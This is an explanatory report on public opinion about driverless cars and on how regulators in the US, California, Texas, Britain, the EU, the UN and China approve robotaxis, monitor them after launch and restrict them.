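National polls show widespread reluctance. Bishop's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, and YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) covers 1,112. In Britain, YouGov (2026) surveyed 5,168 adults, and the Greater London Authority commissioned a poll of 1,053 Londoners, *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026). San Francisco is an exception, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), a poll by GrowSF, a local group that favors driverless cars.

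| Poll | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, US, February 2026 | How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car? | 7% extremely or very, 16% somewhat, 71% not too or not at all |
| YouGov, US, May 2026 | Which is safer to ride in now, a car driven by you or a driverless car? | 72% own driving, 8% driverless |
| YouGov, US, May 2026 | Should driverless taxis be allowed in your city or town? | 31% support, 51% oppose |
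| YouGov, Britain, January 2026 | Should fully driverless cars be allowed on British roads? | 20% should, 62% should not |
| GLA, London, June 2026 | Do you support or oppose driverless taxis in London, in principle? | 29% support, 42% oppose |
| GrowSF, San Francisco, July 2025 | Should driverless vehicles be allowed to carry passengers in the city? | 67% support, 29% oppose |

Britain may be a poor guide to other countries, because Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy. A November 2026 poll reported in Wilson (2026), *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*, found that Toronto residents would accept Waymo tests only with a human driver at the wheel.

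American opinion of driverless cars may be improving, but the evidence is mixed. In 2025, 13% of drivers told AAA, the motoring club, that they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% a year earlier. About six in ten were afraid to ride in one. Between September 2025 and May 2026, the share of Americans who told YouGov that driverless cars would improve road safety rose from 19% to 28%. But in JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), an index of public confidence stood at 39 out of 100 in April, the same as in 2024. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comfort with robotaxis declined over those years.

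### Riders and non-riders

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with riding in one than people who have not. In the Pew survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of non-riders. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car* and found that 72% of riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of non-riders.

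The gap between riders and non-riders could appear even if riding changed nobody's mind, because people who were already comfortable with driverless cars may be more likely to try one. Suppose 25 of every 100 people were comfortable with the idea before any service opened, and five of them try it, along with two of the 75 who were uncomfortable. If nobody changes their mind, five of the seven riders (71%) are comfortable, compared with 20 of the 93 non-riders (22%). Those figures nearly match the survey's.

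Riders also differ from other people in ways that affect their opinions. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden, compared with 1.1% of those 65 and older, and that richer and better-educated people were more likely to have ridden. The same groups tend to be more comfortable with the cars. A better test would offer free rides to a random half of the volunteers and survey everyone before and after.

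### What changes trust

Crash statistics can make people more willing to ride in driverless cars if they believe the numbers. The young Koreans were more willing to ride when they read that the taxi was five times as safe, but the experiment presented that figure as a fact. In May 2026, after Waymo had reported large reductions in injuries, only 7% of Americans told YouGov that a driverless car was safer to ride in than one driven by an average person.

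Dramatic events can also change opinion, though the effect may not last. The share of Americans who told AAA they were too afraid to ride rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after Uber's fatal crash in Tempe and a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system. By 2025 it was back to around 60%. In San Francisco, support rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, even though the Cruise crash and the company's incomplete disclosure came just after the first poll. After the December 2025 blackout, a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 voters, republished by Mass Transit, found that 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings.

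The evidence for independent testing and prompt disclosure mostly shows what people say they want. In YouGov's May survey, 71% of Americans wanted more regulation of driverless cars. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who works with JD Power on its index, thinks trust needs "transparent performance data, governance guardrails and clear accountability". These proposals are sensible, but a demand for openness doesn't show that openness would make people more willing to ride. Researchers could test that by giving similar groups the same crash record and including an outside auditor's findings for only some of them.

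### What people say and what they do

Waymo's ridership kept growing in 2026 even though most Americans said they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car. This is possible because a small minority of people can fill a few thousand cars. In Los Angeles County, 5% of residents had used a driverless ride service in the past year and 28% had used Uber or Lyft, according to LABarometer, a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 residents from February to May 2026.

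In the same survey, safety ratings were a poor guide to behavior. Only 9% of people rated driverless cars safe from accidents, but only 12% rated Uber and Lyft safe, and far more than 12% used them. Women were more likely to feel safe from harassment or crime in a driverless car (21%) than with a ride-hail driver (13%), while men rated the two about equally.

Polls may also overstate how many people have ridden in a driverless car. Batur and Pendyala estimate that 7% of American adults have done so, which would be nearly 19 million people. Waymo had provided very roughly 30 million rides by the end of March 2026, and regular customers took many of those. Some respondents may have been thinking of a car with driver assistance.

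### People who never chose to take part

Ridership doesn't measure the views of people who share the road with driverless cars. Only 22% of Batur and Pendyala's respondents would feel comfortable walking or cycling near one. In YouGov's May survey, 61% of Americans thought a car with an average driver was safer to meet at a crosswalk, and 11% chose a driverless car. Waymo's injury record suggests that the driverless car is safer, but pedestrians who distrust these cars can't opt out the way passengers can.

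Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with driverless cars, but that can't be enough to ban a safer car, because they never agreed to share it with drunk drivers either. Their lack of consent is a better argument for public control over how companies introduce driverless cars. Three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transportation, and riders were about as likely to want this as non-riders.

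Emergency crews have more practical complaints, about cars that wouldn't move and a hotline that kept dispatchers on hold. Much of the public shares their concern. The most common worry in London, at 48%, was how the cars would handle unexpected situations such as emergencies.

Disabled Londoners were more likely than others to have that worry, so companies shouldn't assume that disabled people support the cars just because they may benefit from them. Waymo says British accessibility groups have told it about drivers refusing guide dogs and the difficulty of finding the right vehicle on a busy street. Driverless cars would end the refusals but might not make the right vehicle easier to find.

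Professional drivers could lose their livelihoods, and unions that represent ride-hail drivers do much of the lobbying for tighter limits on robotaxis, according to Mass Transit. In YouGov's May survey, 59% of Americans named job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, as many as named technical malfunctions. Concern about jobs is a reason to consider helping drivers or slowing the expansion, but it has no bearing on how safe the cars are.

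### Should public demand set the legal standard?

Liu and colleagues argue that a law allowing cars that are only as safe as human drivers would erode support among an already skeptical public. Crashes would continue, people would overreact to them, and fewer people would adopt the technology. But they concede that requiring cars to be four or five times as safe could lead to more deaths by keeping the cars from gaining the experience they need to improve. They don't propose that regulators use their findings immediately, and they call the acceptable level of risk a political matter.

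RAND's model supports earlier deployment, but allowing driverless cars on the road won't save lives if people won't ride in them. Shariff and colleagues accept RAND's argument that waiting could lead to many deaths, but warn that early crashes could create a reluctance that is hard to overcome. They suggest that the industry put less emphasis on promises of safety.

For Waymo, the conflict between public demand and early deployment is smaller than it looks. Its 82% reduction in injury crashes makes it more than five times as safe as the human benchmark by that measure, so it may already meet the Korean and Chinese participants' standard for injuries. But showing that a fleet causes less than a fifth as many deaths as human drivers would take about 1.4 billion miles without a death. A legal requirement to prove that before expansion would keep nearly every company from expanding for years.

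The survey ratios are too uncertain to write into law, especially since many of the same people would reject the risk of ordinary driving. Someone who wants a car to be five times as safe can refuse to ride until convinced that it is. Regulators have more reason to protect people who can't refuse, by checking that pedestrians and other groups don't become less safe. They can also require companies to publish their crashes and failures, which would meet much of the public's demand for oversight without keeping safer cars off the road.

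## What regulators require before and after launch

How much evidence a company must produce before launching a driverless car depends on where the car will run. Arizona and Texas mostly accept the company's own statement that its cars are safe, whereas Britain and the European Union require an official to approve the automated driving system (ADS) first. American federal law sets strict standards for the vehicle but none yet for how it drives.

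### Federal certification and the Zoox exemption

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). A vehicle that can't meet one of these standards, for instance because it has no mirrors, needs an exemption from NHTSA.

NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* lists four grounds for a commercial exemption: economic hardship, a new safety feature, low emissions, or overall safety at least equal to that of a compliant vehicle. NHTSA must also invite public comment and find that the exemption is in the public interest. Zoox relied on the overall safety ground. NHTSA (2026) exempted its vehicle from parts of eight standards, including those on windshield wipers, mirrors, brakes and crash protection, from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028. Zoox can build the vehicles under the exemption only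 between those dates. They can stay in service afterward, but the exemption's terms apply to them for life.

NHTSA suggests that applicants with an automated driving system also send a safety case, their test mileage, a list of past crashes and the number of cars per remote assistant. It doesn't require any of these, so even a company that needs federal permission can apply without a safety case.

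NHTSA controls how Zoox uses the vehicles through an operational authorization, a separate document that it can change as the technology develops. According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, Zoox must keep trained remote assistants available at all times, stay off the road in bad weather and refuse unaccompanied children under eight. It must also tell NHTSA about major software releases and report monthly on disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA can suspend or revoke the authorization, and can order every vehicle to stop if it finds imminent danger. According to Claims Journal, the remote operators must also be in the United States, and Zoox must publish maps of where it runs.

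These conditions are sensible, but they apply only because the vehicle has no human controls. Waymo, the largest American operator, needs no exemption because its roughly 4,000 cars have steering wheels. It therefore has fewer federal reporting duties than an operator that had 105 vehicles in July.

### The audit of Tesla's Cybercab

Zoox first tried to certify its vehicle itself. NHTSA inspected two of the vehicles and, in December 2024, reported multiple apparent violations of the standards. Zoox then applied for a demonstration exemption, which NHTSA granted in August 2025 on condition that the company remove or cover any statement that the vehicle met all the standards.

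Tesla has also chosen to certify its own vehicle, the Cybercab. NHTSA opened an audit, AQ26002, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles on September 3, 2026, the day Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says that the agency will examine the data and process behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on a view that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab. NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) reports that Tesla sent dozens of the cars onto the streets that day. The audit did not stop the service, which later expanded to Dallas.

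The missing brake pedal seems to be a bigger problem than the missing steering wheel. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that the standards don't require a steering wheel, although they refer to one indirectly. But NHTSA proposed only in June to drop the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake in vehicles that no human will drive.

If Tesla's certification stands, the company can deploy as many Cybercabs as it likes without public comment or an operational authorization. If the certification fails, Tesla may have to recall the cars or seek an exemption, which would limit it to 2,500 vehicles a year. A rule change in July lets NHTSA exempt vehicles that a company has already built, so existing Cybercabs could qualify. Neither result would show whether the Cybercab drives safely, since the audit covers only the vehicle standards.

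### Removing manual controls and testing the driving

NHTSA wants to make most such exemptions unnecessary. Between March and June 2026 it proposed changes to the standards on gear displays, windshields, tire labels and brakes for vehicles without manual controls. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) notes that these vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance as other cars. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists further planned changes, including to the standards on mirrors, lights and stability control.

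Removing a mirror that nobody will use does no harm, but NHTSA also uses exemptions to set weather limits and require monthly reports for Zoox. If the agency finishes changing the vehicle standards before it has a standard for driving, Zoox could certify new vehicles itself and run them without those conditions.

The driving standard is at an early stage. On March 10, 2026, NHTSA announced that it had begun work on performance requirements for automated driving (RIN 2127-AM99 in the federal agenda). The agency plans to identify behavioral competencies and set a test for each. By law, a federal standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. Morrison told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes.

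This rules out some of the standards that other countries use. Examiners can check whether a car stops for a dummy school bus, but they may disagree about whether it drives like a careful person or whether a safety case is convincing. The American rule will therefore probably consist of pass-or-fail tests, which can miss faults that appear only in untested situations.

NHTSA aims to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. It has also started a three-year, $5 million partnership with an arm of SAE to gather data for the standard. If the partnership began when NHTSA announced it in July 2026, it would end in July 2029, six months after the target for the rule.

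### Crash reports without mileage

After launch, every operator's main federal duty is to report crashes under the Standing General Order. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems from mid-June through December 2025. By July 2026, the agency's contacts with companies about reported crashes, including ones involving driver-assistance systems, had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls. NHTSA is drafting a regulation to replace the order.

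The order helps find defects that cause crashes, but it misses dangerous behavior that hasn't yet hurt anyone. When a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child, the operator has no crash to report, and NHTSA's school bus investigation began with a media report. NHTSA could help fill that gap by requiring every operator to report citations monthly, as Zoox does.

The order also doesn't require companies to report their mileage, so the crash reports alone can't show which companies need attention. If two companies each report 20 injury crashes in a year, but one drove 5 million miles and the other 50 million, the first crashed slightly more often than human drivers do in Waymo's cities, and the second about a tenth as often. David Harkey, president of IIHS, said the institute's study shows that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that federal crash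 reporting is too weak to track their safety as fleets grow much larger.

Companies might object that publishing detailed mileage would reveal their plans to competitors. NHTSA could address this by publishing totals for each city after a delay of a few months. Waymo already publishes its mileage by area and has kept expanding.

### Bills in Congress

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require companies to prepare a safety case for an automated driving system (ADS) and would limit what states and cities can regulate. A House subcommittee passed it by 12 votes to 11 in February. Smart Cities Dive reports that Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against it, though she still expected the parties to agree on a law eventually. According to Congress Docket, a tracking site, the full committee passed a broader bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, by 48 to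 1. That bill's provisions on electronic door latches and misleading claims about automation, which Consumer Reports welcomed, were less divisive.

A draft of the BUILD America 250 Act, a transportation funding bill, also includes a safety case requirement. Manufacturers of automated commercial vehicles, such as trucks, would have to show that each vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. A House committee had approved the bill by the end of July, according to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026). Baker Donelson wrote after the Zoox decision that efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled. Neither bill had made a safety case a federal requirement for robotaxis.

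The hardest dispute is over the states' powers. In July the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for a voluntary pilot program that would override state laws. He also asked for higher limits on exempt vehicles, compulsory safety management systems and national data sharing. A single set of rules would help a company that operates in 15 cities. But NHTSA does not yet have a standard for driving, so overriding state laws could remove the only permits that some operators need without putting anything as demanding in their place.

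### California's two permits

In California, a robotaxi company needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether its cars may drive themselves, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers.

The department issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment. To deploy, a company defines its operational design domain (ODD) and certifies that its cars can obey traffic law there and reach a minimal risk condition. It must also carry at least $5 million in insurance or equivalent cover and give police a plan for dealing with the cars. New rules in 2026 require a developer to complete at least 50,000 test miles before moving to the next stage. Testing over that distance can reveal software that drives clumsily, but it provides little evidence about crash rates. A fleet with the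 same injury crash rate as human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about an 83% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

The new rules also let the department restrict part of a service. In 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether, but in November 2026 it banned Waymo's cars from freeways and let them keep running on surface streets. A regulator that can impose a narrow restriction is more likely to act early, because it doesn't have to shut down a mostly safe service.

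The utilities commission requires a passenger safety plan and quarterly reports. These reports include mileage, so California partly avoids the problem IIHS describes, though only for its own roads.

Until July 2026, California police had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. They can now issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which it must pass on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice serves more as evidence for decisions about the company's permit than as a fine. The company must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct its cars away from an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, one call to Waymo's hotline lasted 53 minutes.

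Representative Kevin Mullin's bill in Congress would set the same two time limits nationally. Fischer reports that officials could close an area to driverless cars for up to 72 hours, and that companies would face civil penalties for failing to comply.

### Texas, Arizona and New York

Texas began requiring a state permit for commercial driverless service in 2026, under a 2025 law. To get one, a company states that its cars can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition, that they meet federal standards or have an exemption, and that they are insured. It also files a plan for emergency crews. The state doesn't test the cars or review a safety case, but it can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the cars endanger the public. Cities can't add their own rules.

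Arizona asks for a similar written statement and a plan for police. Its main safeguard is the power to intervene once the cars are on the road. In 2018, the governor suspended Uber's testing about a week after the fatal crash in Tempe.

These light rules let companies gather evidence that places with stricter rules now use. Waymo has driven more rider-only miles around Phoenix than in any other area. But people in Arizona bore the risk during that time, and the state did little to check Uber's safety drivers before one of the company's cars killed someone.

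New York State allows companies to test automated cars only with a person ready to take over, and New York City requires its own testing permit. In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow limited driverless services outside the city because it lacked support in the legislature. The delay protects New Yorkers from new faults in driverless cars but leaves them exposed to the existing risk from human drivers. It also means nobody is gathering evidence on how driverless cars perform on the city's crowded streets.

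### Britain's authorization scheme

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorize a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. This test depends on the government's statement of safety principles, which uses the standard of a careful and competent driver. The vehicle also needs ordinary type approval.

Every authorized vehicle must have an authorized self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer, that takes responsibility for how it drives. If nobody on board can take over, a licensed operator must also manage the journey, including any breakdowns. The government can fine these companies, order them to correct a problem, and change, suspend or withdraw an authorization.

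The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes rather than to assign blame, much as the NTSB does in America. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, and managers can go to prison for it. This gives officials some protection against incomplete accounts like Cruise's, although they still have to discover that something is missing.

The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, it can issue permits of up to five years for pilot passenger services without a driver. The local licensing authority must consent to a taxi-like service, which in London gives Transport for London a veto.

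### European approval and the new UN rules

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles that run in a defined area or on a fixed route, or that park themselves. An approval authority reviews the manufacturer's safety argument, audits its safety management, and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. After launch, the manufacturer must report serious incidents quickly and its wider safety record regularly. An authority can withdraw the approval. Each member country still decides where the cars may operate. Germany, for example, requires approval of the operating area and a human technical supervisor who can deactivate the car remotely.

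The regulation suggests no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation, though it does not set this as a fixed limit. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the American rate of 1.10 in 2025. Proving a rate that low would take 750 million miles without a death, according to the zero-event rule.

The regulation originally allowed only small production runs, which for cars meant 1,500 of each type a year. A fleet of that size, with each car driving 1,000 miles a week, would need almost ten years to cover 750 million miles. This limit reduces the harm a bad system can do, but it also slows the collection of evidence that would justify lifting it. In March 2025 the European Commission promised to allow unlimited numbers, starting with automated parking, and to extend the regulation to more uses.

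A United Nations forum took the same approach on June 24, 2026, when it adopted a regulation on automated driving systems and a matching global technical regulation. Once the UN regulation takes effect, countries that apply it, including EU members, Britain and Japan, can recognize each other's approvals. The technical regulation is for a different group that includes the United States and China, both of which voted for it. According to NHTSA, the draft required manufacturers to have a safety management system, a valid safety case and a way to monitor the cars after launch.

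The vote doesn't change American law. The United States has agreed to begin its own process for considering the rules, and NHTSA would still have to turn them into objective tests. UN approval doesn't give a robotaxi company a taxi license or access to a particular city's streets.

### China's permits and national standards

China regulates driverless vehicles nationally and also requires local permission to operate them. Under a pilot scheme that four ministries announced in November 2023, a manufacturer and an operator apply jointly with a city. The vehicle must pass tests and a safety assessment before the ministries allow it on that city's roads. Robotaxi companies also obtain local permits, which typically allow testing with a safety driver first, then driverless testing, and then paid rides. Cities can suspend these permits or limit them to certain districts.

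China's mandatory national standards on cybersecurity, software updates and data recorders began to apply to new vehicle types in January 2026. Its industry ministry has also drafted a mandatory safety standard for automated driving. Chinese officials may therefore see as much evidence as European officials do. The public sees much less, because the government doesn't publish crash data for driverless fleets.

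### Who is legally responsible for the driving

Laws on driverless cars have to specify who is responsible for traffic violations and crashes. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system (ADS) as the driver under traffic law. In Britain, the regulator can penalize the authorized company, and a person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. In Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a driverless car is liable when the car is at fault in a crash, but can recover what they paid from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

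The practical differences are small for robotaxis, because the company that runs the car often controls the software too, but they would matter more for privately owned cars. An owner who never touched the controls shouldn't get a traffic ticket for a software error, but might reasonably be responsible for ignoring a warning about a dirty sensor.

A victim can usually claim compensation from an insurer or sue the company without waiting for a regulator. But compensation won't by itself stop the rest of the fleet from making the same mistake.

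### Approval before launch or monitoring afterward

Supporters of requiring approval before launch argue that the public shouldn't have to discover faults that a competent reviewer could have found. Uber's software didn't account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and a basic test could have revealed that before anyone died. Supporters of launching first reply that no reviewer can predict how software will behave over millions of miles, and that if the cars are already safer than human drivers, people will die because of the delay. Waymo's record supports their position, since the company built that record without federal approval of its software.

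Much of the disagreement is about how quickly a regulator learns of a fault after launch and how much it can do about it. In the school bus case, NHTSA opened its evaluation 58 days after Waymo released the faulty software, and the violations continued after the fix. Monitoring worked poorly here, but a single approval at launch would have done no better, because the fault arrived in an update.

A regulator therefore needs some control over updates as well as the launch. Inspecting every release would delay urgent fixes, so the European and UN rules require audits of how a manufacturer manages changes, and NHTSA requires Zoox to report major releases. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a national program, AV STEP, that would have added independent assessments of companies' safety cases and processes (NHTSA, 2025). Because participation was to be voluntary, the companies that most needed checking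 could have stayed out.

The stronger case is for a modest review before launch and strict reporting requirements afterward. The review should look for faults that tests can find, such as failing to stop for a school bus. Reports should cover mileage, violations and blocked roads as well as crashes, because problems will appear in this data sooner than in the number of deaths.

### Expansion in stages

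A regulator can also limit how fast a fleet grows. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot programs and adaptable rules in 2016, and Salako and Muhammad have described a way to calculate how much more driving a fleet's record can justify. NHTSA has taken this general approach with Zoox, whose authorization can start with a small service and expand. California also issues permits in stages, and Waymo voluntarily caps the mileage of some new releases.

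These schemes mostly let officials or managers decide when a problem is bad enough to justify a pause. NHTSA, for example, can suspend Zoox's authorization at its discretion. Discretion is useful when something unexpected happens, but it also lets a company argue after every incident that no pause is needed. That would be harder to argue if the company and the regulator agreed before an expansion on what would trigger a pause.

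Suppose a company has 500 cars that together drive 6.5 million miles a quarter. If they crashed at the same rate as human drivers in Waymo's cities, they would have about 25 injury crashes a quarter. A rule that pauses expansion when a fleet reaches 25 injury crashes in a quarter would almost never stop a fleet as safe as Waymo's, which would average about four. It would stop a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers about half the time, and would almost always stop one twice as dangerous.

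A trigger based on serious-injury crashes would be much less effective. Human drivers would have only about 1.4 of these crashes over the same distance. If the rule paused expansion after four, it would catch the fleet that is twice as dangerous only about 30% of the time in any one quarter. Regulators should therefore base numerical triggers on common events and investigate each serious crash separately.

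Some failures, such as driving on with a person underneath the car, should lead to a pause after a single case. For others, such as passing a stopped school bus, the pause could apply only to certain streets or hours. The agreement should also specify what the company must show before it resumes. In 2026 Waymo began returning to freeways before all its cars had the new construction-zone software. A rule set in advance could have settled whether that was acceptable.

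The table compares the evidence that each system requires for a driverless passenger service:

| Jurisdiction | Documents before launch | Driving tests or miles before launch | Evidence after launch | What officials can withdraw or restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal, ordinary car | Company certifies the vehicle standards | None for the ADS | Crash reports, without mileage | Can order a recall |
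| US federal, exempt vehicle (Zoox) | Proof of equal vehicle safety; safety case suggested | No fixed minimum | Crash reports, plus monthly reports on citations and other events | Exemption or operational authorization |
| California | ODD, company certifications, police plan, passenger safety plan | At least 50,000 test miles per stage | Crashes, mileage, stoppages, police notices | Either permit, or access to certain roads |
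| Texas | Company statement, emergency plan | None set by the state | Federal crash reports; state can act on danger | State authorization |
| Arizona | Company statement, police plan | None set by the state | Federal crash reports; state can act on danger | Permission to operate |
| New York | Application to test | No route to driverless service | Reports from supervised testing | Testing permission |
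| Britain, full scheme from 2027 | Evidence that the car meets the safety principles | Assessment before authorization | Company data, annual review, incident investigations | Authorization or operator's license |
| European Union | Safety argument, audit of safety management | Track and public-road tests | Incident and regular safety reports | Type approval; national permission to operate |
| UN rules, once a country applies them | Safety case, safety management system | Tests of the ADS | Monitoring by the manufacturer | Approval, under the country's own law |
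| China | Vehicle safety assessment, joint application with a city | Track and road tests, then staged local permits | Reports to officials, mostly unpublished | Vehicle access or local permit |
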